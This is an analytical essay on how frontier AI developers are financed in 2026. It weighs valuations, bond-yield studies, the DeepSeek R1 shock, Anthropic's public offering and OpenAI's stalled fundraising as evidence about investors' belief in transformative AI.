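Deutscher writes that several of Anthropic's investors thought a $1.5 trillion valuation was unrealistic, and that one suggested something closer to $1 trillion. With A and C as above, p is 5.1 percent at the higher valuation and 2.6 percent at the lower one. But an investor who thinks the ordinary business alone is worth $1.5 trillion doesn't need a transformative payoff to justify that valuation. It is about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, which is high, but revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year. The valuations of companies with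 large sales therefore can't show how much investors are paying for the prospect of transformative AI.

### Developers with no revenue

A developer that sells nothing is a better test, and the clearest case is Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that SSI plans to build safe superintelligence, meaning AI that outsmarts humans, without releasing any products first.

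Investors valued SSI at $5 billion in September 2024 and at more than $30 billion a few months later (Fortune, 2025). The company had no revenue at either time. Calcalist describes a $2 billion round at a $32 billion valuation and lists Alphabet and the chip company Nvidia among SSI's backers.

In July 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest more in SSI. Neither company disclosed the amount, but *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected it to pay for a tenfold increase in compute within 12 months. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (智东西, 2026) cites press reports of a $5 billion investment and the data company PitchBook's estimate that SSI had already raised $7 billion. Together, these figures put the funding of SSI, which has 33 people listed on LinkedIn, at about $12 billion.

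| | Revenue in Q3 2026 | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | None reported | About $12 billion since 2024 | $32 billion before Nvidia's 2026 investment |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $122 billion in March 2026, and $11 billion in November | $1.25 trillion |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | $141.1 billion by June 2026, of which $110.8 billion came in the first half of that year | $1.5 trillion hoped for |

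By ordinary standards, $12 billion is a very large sum for a company without a product, but it is about a tenth of what OpenAI raised in March 2026 and would have covered less than four months of Anthropic's computing costs at their third-quarter rate.

If SSI had no ordinary business value, and the payoff were again $20 trillion, a valuation of $32 billion would imply a p of 0.16 percent, or about 1 in 600. Even that may be too high, because investors could also hope that SSI will sell ordinary products or that a larger company will buy it for its researchers. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a product might be close. Nvidia had a further motive to invest, since SSI had mostly used Google's chips until then.

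One explanation for the difference in scale is that investors want proof, and outsiders can't easily judge secret research. Hall and Lerner describe this problem for research companies in general. Nvidia invested after SSI gave it an unusually close look at confidential work, but SSI could hardly show the same work to thousands of investors without also informing its competitors. Sales let a developer demonstrate that its models are useful without revealing how it built them.

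SSI may also have wanted less money. It announced in July that its research had only now become "worth scaling", and a small team running early experiments wouldn't need $100 billion. If this explains most of the gap, a frontier developer with weak sales could still raise very large sums, but not if investors mainly wanted proof.

One company is too little evidence to decide between these explanations. Nvidia reportedly has a similar arrangement of money and computing power with Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati. But both cases involve founders with exceptional reputations. A less famous team with the same plan would probably raise much less.

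The known cases suggest that investors will fund a serious research company on the prospect of transformative AI alone, but no company has yet paid for computing on the scale of Anthropic or OpenAI this way. Those two raised their largest sums when they could show investors both billions of dollars in sales and a possible transformative payoff.

### What developers have told investors

When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It later advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed.

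The cap limited A for these investors. Someone who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, however valuable OpenAI became. OpenAI has since dropped the cap, and in 2026 it showed partners a forecast of $350 billion in revenue for 2030, a more conventional reason to invest.

The warning about money also points to a weakness in the valuation formula, which assumes that shareholders can collect the payoff and spend it. A government might tax away most of the payoff or take over the company. AI might make goods so plentiful that being rich hardly matters, or it might kill everyone, including the shareholders. Each of these possibilities lowers A, even for an investor who is sure the company will succeed technically.

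AI-driven research is central to Anthropic's Form S-1. Mowshowitz summarizes the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to speed up AI research so that each model helps build a better one. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it doesn't achieve this.

Investors who accept this have a strong reason to fund research at a loss, because a lead of a few months could grow into a much larger one. But they also have a reason to abandon a developer that falls behind, since it may never catch up. Investors who believe in closing the loop therefore base their funding less on profit margins and more on which developer is ahead, though sales still matter if investors use them to judge the developers' positions.

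In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Buyers wouldn't have a full claim on the payoff, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

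A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of its board, so shareholders can't simply vote in directors who would put profit first. The founders will jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. A careful investor would count only the part of the payoff that such a board might pass on to shareholders.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's Form S-1 makes it sound as much like a normal company as possible and mentions existential risk only briefly. That would make sense for a company selling shares to people who don't all expect transformative AI. Investors who don't expect it can buy the shares for C and treat pA as a bonus.

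### What interest rates reveal about belief in transformative AI

The few investors who choose to fund AI developers may be far more optimistic than other investors. Government bonds have many more buyers, so their prices could show how widely investors believe in transformative AI, though not which company they expect to win.

In the valuation, p is the product of q, the chance that someone builds transformative AI, and s, the chance that this company captures the payoff if someone does. A p of 5 percent could mean that q is 20 percent and s is 25 percent. Bond prices can at best give information only about q.

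A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding the bond until it is repaid. When the price rises, the yield falls. The real interest rate is the return after inflation, which economists can read fairly directly from inflation-linked government bonds, such as TIPS in the United States.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting transformative AI should push real interest rates up. People have less reason to save if they expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years, and those who expect to be richer also have more reason to borrow. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

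A standard equation for this, in simplified form, is

r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. The factor γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, growth is 2 percent and there is no risk of extinction, r is 3 percent. Expecting growth of 5 percent would raise r to 6 percent, and so would a yearly extinction risk of 3 percent with growth still at 2 percent.

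Chow and colleagues consider AI with much larger effects than these. They define aligned transformative AI, which serves human interests, as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction.

To check the link between growth and interest rates, the paper compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. But these countries have issued such bonds for only a few decades, so the long periods overlap and there are few independent cases. The paper also used professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates on ordinary bonds, with similar results.

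In their original forum post, *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued from the low real interest rates of the time that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know.) They concluded that either transformative AI was probably more than 30 years away or the market was badly wrong.

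On this view, anyone who funds a frontier developer for the transformative payoff is betting against the bond market. Interest rates still didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations in March 2026, when Halperin discussed why in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

Share prices are harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth may raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. The risk of extinction also lowers share prices. In the valuation formula, widespread belief in transformative AI could raise p while lowering A.

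### Objections to reading interest rates this way

The equation treats growth as more of the same consumption. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI brings new kinds of goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them.

Investors can also expect growth and be very unsure of it. Wachter and Wachter built a model that infers the growth rate investors expect from spending on AI. Long-run growth in the model averages about 7 percent a year but is very risky. The risk makes safe bonds more attractive, so the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points.

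Many other things can move interest rates by half a point. Horwich (2026) writes in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that data center construction was pushing American rates up while weak housing investment was pulling them down. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) mention a Federal Reserve governor's argument that policies such as tariffs were strongly lowering the underlying rate. These effects could easily hide the effect of a moderate belief in transformative AI.

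Other models differ on whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. In Maresca (2025), people compete to own wealth before transformative AI arrives, and interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough. In a later model by the same economist, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI can automate most human work and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero.

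The later model gets this result by separating people who own shares in AI from people who live on wages. The shareholders get rich, while the wage earners may expect to earn less and buy safe bonds as protection. If the wage earners have more influence on bond prices, yields can fall while the economy booms. Low interest rates would then be compatible with widespread belief in transformative AI.

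### How bond yields move when AI models come out

One way to separate AI's effect on interest rates from other influences is to look at how rates move around AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured yields on ordinary US government bonds and TIPS from up to 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it.

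Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the fall came before the release, perhaps because some outside experts had already tried the models.

Many releases came close together, especially in 2025, so Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that allows several releases to affect the same day. They tested the result in two main ways. First, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times, to see how often chance produced as large a change. Second, they kept the release dates and shifted the bond yield series by up to 199 trading days in either direction.

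They also sorted the releases by whether each was good news about the speed of progress, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Users' median date for the first general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13.

The table gives p-values, which are unrelated to p in the valuation formula. A p-value is roughly the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, so smaller values are stronger evidence of an effect. The p-values in the table are adjusted for the many bonds tested.

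| | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| All releases, shifted yields | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Forecast date moved closer, random dates | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Forecast date moved closer, shifted yields | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Forecast date moved away, random dates | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Forecast date moved away, shifted yields | 1.00 | 1.00 |

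The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and for releases that made general AI seem closer, but weak for the longer period when all releases are counted together. The direction of the good-news result stayed the same when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three releases, and was similar in each part of the sample. An earlier version of their study, covering releases in 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields.

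Bond investors seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predicted. Taken literally, a standard model would mean that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, each release could have reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Both explanations are hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large.

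They consider several other explanations. One is Maresca's, in which people who price bonds lose out from AI. Another is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier and they save much of the gain, which pushes yields down.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) also question whether falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth. They argue that good AI news could make government debt safer by improving the government's finances. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against an American government default, which counts against this explanation, but they can't rule it out.

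The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and Nvidia's share price mostly moved no differently around releases than at other times. This also leaves open whether investors expect AI companies to keep the gains from faster progress.

A low bond yield therefore can't show that investors dismiss transformative AI, and high valuations for AI developers wouldn't prove that most investors believe in it. A few optimistic funds and companies can supply $122 billion in a private round even if everyone else thinks it's a bad investment. A developer that sells shares to the public needs more buyers, and skeptics can bet against it, so its valuation should depend less on the most optimistic investors.

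The type of model also seems to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, which builds on Andrews and Farboodi's work, found that long-term yields fell around closed releases but rose around open-weight ones, perhaps because investors expect closed models to enrich their developers' shareholders and open ones to spread the gains more widely. If so, investors already think open-weight competition lowers A. But under Chow and colleagues' equation, yields could also rise because investors expect open models to speed up growth or make a catastrophe more likely. If Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists can check whether they fall when a strong open-weight model comes out, as they should if the first explanation is right.

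## How funding responded to price shocks and weak sales

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so their record is too short for that check. Rougher evidence comes from three occasions when investors faced bad news about prices or sales: the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, and OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn.

If the squeeze argument is right, investors should respond to price shocks and weak sales by offering less money or asking for a larger stake in return, and developers should then plan to buy less compute. If the expectations argument is right, investors should keep funding a developer on similar terms as long as they think it can still reach transformative AI.

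### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on math and coding tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, used about $5.6 million of rented computing time. Many people mistook this for the full cost of developing the model, but it excluded salaries and earlier experiments.

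On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost almost $600 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day.

Investors had two reasons to sell Nvidia shares. If a good model needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. If anyone could download a model nearly as good as OpenAI's, the closed developers might not earn enough to keep buying chips. Only the second reason is part of the squeeze argument, and Nvidia's share price doesn't show how much each one mattered. Meta's shares rose about 2 percent that day, which fits Lovely's point that cheap AI helps companies that use it to improve other services.

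OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shares at the time, so their next funding rounds are better evidence. Anthropic offers a fairly clean before-and-after comparison. In early January, before R1 came out, the press reported that it was in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of about $60 billion. In March, it raised $3.5 billion, 75 percent more than the reported plan, at a nearly unchanged valuation of $61.5 billion.

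OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round at the end of March, at almost twice the previous October's valuation. The Japanese investment company SoftBank led the round and was to pay in stages, and some of the money depended on changes to OpenAI's corporate structure.

The table covers both companies from the last round before R1 to spring 2026. The financial news site Caproasia lists Anthropic's September and November 2025 rounds, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the terms of OpenAI's March 2026 round.

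| | Developer | Raised, billions of dollars | Valuation, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | 6.6 | 157 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | 3.5 | 61.5 |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | 40 | 300 |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | 13 | 183 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | up to 15 | 350 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | 122 | 852 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 65 | 965 |

Spending plans went up too. Eight days after Nvidia's fall, Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors it would spend about $75 billion on capital projects in 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. In July, it raised the figure to $85 billion. Meta raised its plan in April. One sign of retreat came in February, when analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had given up some data center leases, but Microsoft kept to its plan of spending about $80 billion that financial year. OpenAI's operating costs rose from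 about $12.5 billion in 2024 to $34 billion in 2025.

This looks bad for the squeeze argument, but R1 never fully tested it because the closed developers' sales didn't suffer. Prices did come under pressure. On January 31, OpenAI released o3-mini at 63 percent less per token than the model it replaced, though it had announced o3-mini in December, before R1 came out. Customers bought so much more that OpenAI's revenue still more than tripled in 2025. Investors who cared only about future sales would have had good reason to keep investing.

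R1 was also good news about AI progress because it showed that a fairly simple training method could produce a strong reasoning model. Companies with more computers could use the same method on a larger scale. Dario Amodei argued at the time that when training gets cheaper, developers spend more on it, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. An investor who agreed could have expected lower future margins at OpenAI but also expected transformative AI sooner, and so been willing to pay more for a stake in the company.

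R1 may also have done harm that the funding rounds don't show. For example, the table would still show a large rise in OpenAI's valuation even if R1 had cut it by a fifth, from $375 billion to the $300 billion reported in March 2025. A loss on that scale is less likely for Anthropic, whose valuation after R1 was about the same as in its January talks, but a reported figure from unfinished talks is an imprecise baseline. At most, the episode rules out the idea that one dramatic fall in prices makes investors stop funding AI companies.

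### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic sought funding on the public market less than three weeks after disclosing a weaker quarter. Its revenue growth had slowed from 144 to 47 percent, it had returned to an operating loss, and lower prices had reduced its revenue by about $600 million.

Anthropic (2026) put the total proceeds of its offering at $93.5 billion when the sale closed on November 20. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold some of their own shares. Many news reports, including Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), give a figure of $81 billion, which covers only the basic offering of 980 million shares at $83 each that Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18. The banks running the sale could buy another 147 million shares at the same price, and they bought all of them.

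| | Plan of November 17 | Pricing on November 18 | Closing on November 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 | $83 |
| Shares in the public offering | 825 million | 980 million | 1,127 million |
| Value of the public offering | $58 to $64 billion | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Anthropic's part, before fees | $56 to $63 billion | $79.4 billion | $91.6 billion |

Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately, at the same $83, to seven chipmakers and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which brought the total it raised to $117.6 billion before fees. A few days before pricing, investors had ordered close to seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). Those orders overstate real demand, because investors who expect to get only a fraction of their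 order tend to order more than they want.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic aimed to raise around $100 billion at a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. It raised more than that, but the price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.49 trillion, at the bottom of the range. Over the summer, investors had expected $2 trillion.

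The lower valuation meant Anthropic had to sell a larger share of the company to raise the same amount. It sold 7.9 percent to raise $117.6 billion at a valuation of $1.49 trillion, when 5.9 percent would have been enough at $2 trillion. The extra 2 percent was a real cost to existing shareholders, but it did not stop Anthropic from buying computers.

It is hard to say how much of that cost came from the weaker quarter, because share prices were falling generally. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, had dropped 13 percent since early October. The same percentage fall from $2 trillion would have put Anthropic's value at $1.74 trillion, about halfway to the actual figure. But the $2 trillion was only a hope, and shares in young companies usually fall further than the index when investors become nervous.

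Some investors worried about competition. In *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026), Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, said Anthropic's valuation was too high given the many unknowns about "moats", meaning lasting advantages over competitors. He didn't say whether he meant open or closed competitors.

Mowshowitz, writing in late October, blames the slow third quarter mainly on Anthropic's own products and on other closed developers. He says users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, the company's rules on storing customer data hindered its strongest model, Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that people use less AI in the summer. GPT-6 Astra came out only in September, so it can't explain much of the quarter. He doesn't list open-weight models as a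 cause, even though Kimi K3 came out in July.

Growth had stopped slowing by the time of the sale. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, according to Huxiu. At that monthly rate, revenue would grow about 48 percent in three months, almost the same as in the third quarter.

Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, so the company could in principle have charged about $20 billion more for what it sold. By December 4, they were 45 percent above the offering price, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That puts Anthropic's value at roughly $2.2 trillion, above what investors had hoped for in the summer. The "disappointing" valuation of November 18 may therefore reflect a bad week for technology shares and cautious bankers more than the third quarter.

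Anthropic didn't plan to buy less compute after its loss. According to Nolan, it intends to replace expensive short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity, much of it in its own dedicated data centers, a program it calls Anthropic Direct. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. The proceeds of the share sale bring the total to about $264 billion, nearly four times the commitments due in the following twelve months.

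The prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers, includes advice to try "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms". This fits the expectations argument, but an investor who expected ordinary software profits could also have defended the price, about 18 times October's annualized revenue, so the offering only weakly supports that argument. It is somewhat better evidence against the claim that a price cut of a few percent, together with one poor quarter, scares investors off.

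### OpenAI's fundraising and flat revenue

OpenAI had more trouble raising money that autumn. In September, it tried to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Too few investors signed up, so it lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By November 6, it had investors for about $11 billion and had to extend the deadline. In early December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier.

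OpenAI had expected about $70 billion by the end of the year. If it had grown steadily towards that figure, it would have reached nearly $63 billion by the end of November, which is consistent with reports that it was about 20 percent short.

It is natural to read this as one story, in which sales stalled and investors backed away. The dates don't support that.

| 2026 | |
|---|---|
| September | OpenAI seeks $30 billion and releases GPT-6 Astra |
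| October 8 | The press reports that annualized revenue is much lower than investors had believed |
| November 2 | The press reports that OpenAI has raised less than half of its original target |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| December 4 | The press reports that annualized revenue has been flat for two months |

The fundraising trouble began before sales flattened. When investors turned down the original terms, the latest full quarter showed revenue growth of almost 50 percent, and GPT-6.2 was not yet on sale. Flat sales may have made it harder to finish the round in November, as Forlini suggests, but they can't explain why the round started badly.

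The October revenue news is a better candidate. It reflected only a change in how OpenAI counted partners' sales, but it made the company look smaller. AI shares fell sharply on the report, according to the headline of Wheatley (2026), *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, points instead to the general mood, as shares in Google, Amazon and Intel had also dropped and investors were asking how the industry would ever repay its debts.

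Anthropic competed with OpenAI for investors' money as well as for customers. Anyone who wanted to own part of a frontier developer could wait a few weeks and buy Anthropic shares, which would be easy to resell, and Anthropic's losses were far smaller than OpenAI's. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's offering. Two others thought OpenAI might eventually have to go public at less than $1.25 trillion.

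OpenAI's price of $1.25 trillion was also high for what it offered. It was 47 percent more than the company was worth in March and 25 times its annualized revenue of $50 billion. Counting partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does, raises annualized revenue to about $70 billion and lowers the ratio to about 18, the same as in Anthropic's offering. Even on that basis, investors were asked to pay as much per dollar of sales for OpenAI as for Anthropic, though OpenAI was growing more slowly and losing much more money. These terms seem enough to explain the weak response.

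#### Who took the sales

Three explanations for the flat revenue were in circulation: a bad model, closed competitors and cheap open-weight models.

The Wall Street Journal's sources put much of the blame for the weak sales on GPT-6.2. Some early testers had strongly disliked it. The AI investor Matt Shumer found it almost unusable for really complex tasks, and in one test of coding agents it scored no better than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier. But GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last two weeks of the two flat months. Its poor reception can explain why a hoped-for jump in sales never came, but not why sales were already flat in October, before its release.

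Competition from closed models fits the timing of OpenAI's flat revenue better. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had put pressure on prices at the top of the range, were both on sale by mid-October. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by $10 billion in the month when OpenAI's did not grow. Google's next model, Neon, was gaining customers by late November.

Open-weight models get little of the blame. Forlini mentions one, Amazon's Ergo, but it came out in the first week of December, too late to have affected the figures. The investor Steve Eisman comes closer to the squeeze argument when he says that customers can easily switch between language models and that cheap alternatives make it hard for developers to keep their prices up. But his claim is about the whole industry, and cheap closed models such as Gemini 4 Argon would put the same pressure on prices.

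The revenue figure deserves some suspicion. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). It declined to tell Forlini how it makes the calculation. OpenAI describes itself as "rapidly growing", and its advertising business went from $2 billion to $3 billion a year in less than a month, but the $3 billion figure is based on a single day, Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days in the United States.

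#### What happened to OpenAI's spending

OpenAI's expected spending rose while its fundraising was going badly. It now expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, $20 billion more than it had forecast, even though it raised its revenue forecast by about $5 billion. Its planned outlays for the year must therefore have grown by roughly $25 billion. Some of this increase is for consumer devices and a chip of its own design, not research. Still, research didn't slow down in October. In the four weeks to October 18, OpenAI ran 1.68 times as many experiments per experimenter as in the previous year's baseline.

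Neither Forlini nor Huxiu reports any cut to OpenAI's compute plans. The only training pause they describe was for safety research. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its strongest model, and it later wrote that it had lost ground to competitors as a result.

OpenAI could afford to ignore a disappointing funding round because it had savings. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. By early November, OpenAI had $11 billion of the $30 billion it wanted from the round. The $19 billion shortfall equals about five months of its cash use at the 2026 rate.

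A longer stall would be far more serious. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion and cash use of $40 billion in 2027. If revenue stayed at $50 billion instead, gross profit would be about $24 billion lower, assuming the 2025 gross margin of 43 percent. Cash use would rise to about $64 billion, and OpenAI's savings would last two years. If OpenAI couldn't reduce its serving costs because it had already committed to the computers, cash use would rise by the full $55 billion to $95 billion, and its savings would run out in about 16 months.

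The first visible response was a change in priorities. In an internal memo in early December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees that until the company goes public, its main measure of success would be "time-discounted revenue" rather than the number of users, which means favoring work that brings in money soon. OpenAI also reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to the coding tool formerly called Cursor. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that companies short of money in 2008 protected development and cut long-term research, and Brockman's instruction favors the same shift. If funding pressure is affecting OpenAI, it may change which experiments get computers well before it changes the number of computers.

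### The fall in technology shares on December 4

The report of OpenAI's flat revenue immediately lowered other companies' share prices. On December 4, the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of shares on that exchange, fell 2.4 percent and Nvidia fell 7.8 percent, according to *钱”途未卜* (卓 and 陈, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell 12 percent. Shares in chipmakers, energy companies and contractors that build data centers also fell.

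Investors had other bad news besides OpenAI's revenue. The day before, senators had harshly questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a public hearing. Investors also expected higher interest rates, and analysts at the investment bank Evercore warned that the Federal Reserve might have to raise them at each of its next two meetings. Higher rates hurt technology companies in particular because they increasingly borrow to build data centers. Nvidia also disclosed a serious weakness in its financial controls, but only after trading had closed, so the disclosure can't have contributed to that day's fall.

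Anthropic's shares ended the day roughly where they began, so investors seem to have treated the news as a problem for OpenAI and its suppliers. If they had concluded that cheap models were ruining the business of selling AI, Anthropic's shares should have fallen along with everything else, and probably further. One day's trading is weak evidence, though. Some buyers may have expected Anthropic to gain OpenAI's customers while others worried about margins, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

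OpenAI gets much of its computing power on its suppliers' credit. Oracle has borrowed heavily to fulfil a contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion, and on December 4 the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record high. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data center in Ohio that OpenAI is leasing. In August, Nvidia joined six financial companies in a plan to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure, but by November 19 the plan had not paid for anything.

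A loss of confidence in OpenAI's sales could disrupt its compute plans even if no shareholder sells. If lenders charge Oracle more, Oracle will ask a higher price for the next data center or decline to build it. The funding rounds don't show this effect, which falls on future capacity rather than on computers already in use. Eisman considers it the larger danger because, if OpenAI or Anthropic struggled to meet its infrastructure commitments, the trouble could spread through the whole supply chain.

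### Why these episodes leave the cause open

A useful test of the two arguments would be a developer that still has the best models but earns less because open-weight models have forced its prices down. Its funding should shrink if the squeeze argument is right, but not if the expectations argument is right, because the developer is still as likely as before to reach transformative AI first.

None of the three episodes looks like this. After R1, prices fell but sales rose. Anthropic's price cuts were small next to its growth. OpenAI did lose momentum, but largely to closed competitors with better or cheaper models, and in that case both arguments lead to the same forecast. Even an investor who cares only about the transformative payoff should hesitate to back a developer that seems to be falling behind, so OpenAI's autumn was bad for both the ordinary business and p in the valuation formula.

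Model quality affects both sales and funding. A weak model loses customers and worries investors, so sales and funding fall together even if investors never look at the sales. Funding can also tighten while sales grow, as when OpenAI found it harder to raise money even though its revenue was still rising fast.

The autumn 2026 episodes are also not independent of each other, because Anthropic and OpenAI approached many of the same investors in the same weeks, during the same fall in share prices. Some of Anthropic's $117.6 billion might otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Counting one episode as support for the expectations argument and the other as support for the squeeze argument would count a single decision twice. Together the two companies raised around $130 billion that autumn, which matters more for the race as a whole and is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of money for frontier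 developers.

As Anthropic's shares trade for longer, changes in their price around open-weight releases should become better evidence than funding rounds, which happen only once or twice a year. Amazon's Ergo would have been a natural first case, but it came out in the same week as Huang's hearing and the news about OpenAI, so any effect on the share price is probably impossible to isolate.

Weak sales will take longer to show up in spending than in share prices, because existing contracts and savings delay any cuts. If weak sales do reduce OpenAI's research compute, the first sign will probably be that it signs fewer new contracts in 2027.

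## Funding that does not depend on selling access to models

Google can pay for AI research with the profits of its search engine, and Meta with those of Facebook and Instagram. Suppliers, lenders, sovereign wealth funds and governments also put money into AI for their own reasons. If these funders keep funding AI while open-weight models push prices down, different companies may take the lead in the race without it slowing down.

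### Parent companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

The table compares, in billions of dollars, their spending in the third quarter of 2026 with the cash their businesses brought in. The Amazon and Microsoft figures come from two Chinese financial news articles, Wallstreetcn's *现金流“烧穿了”！* and Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

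| | Capital spending | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Capital spending planned for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 42.3 | −9.1 | 195 to 205 |
| Amazon | 75.9 | about 42 | −33.5 | about 220 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 32.8 | −2.1 | 135 to 145 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | – | +18.6 | 170 |

Amazon's operating cash flow is an estimate, calculated by adding its capital spending to its (negative) free cash flow. This method doesn't work for Microsoft because its capital spending includes leased equipment that it pays for over several years.

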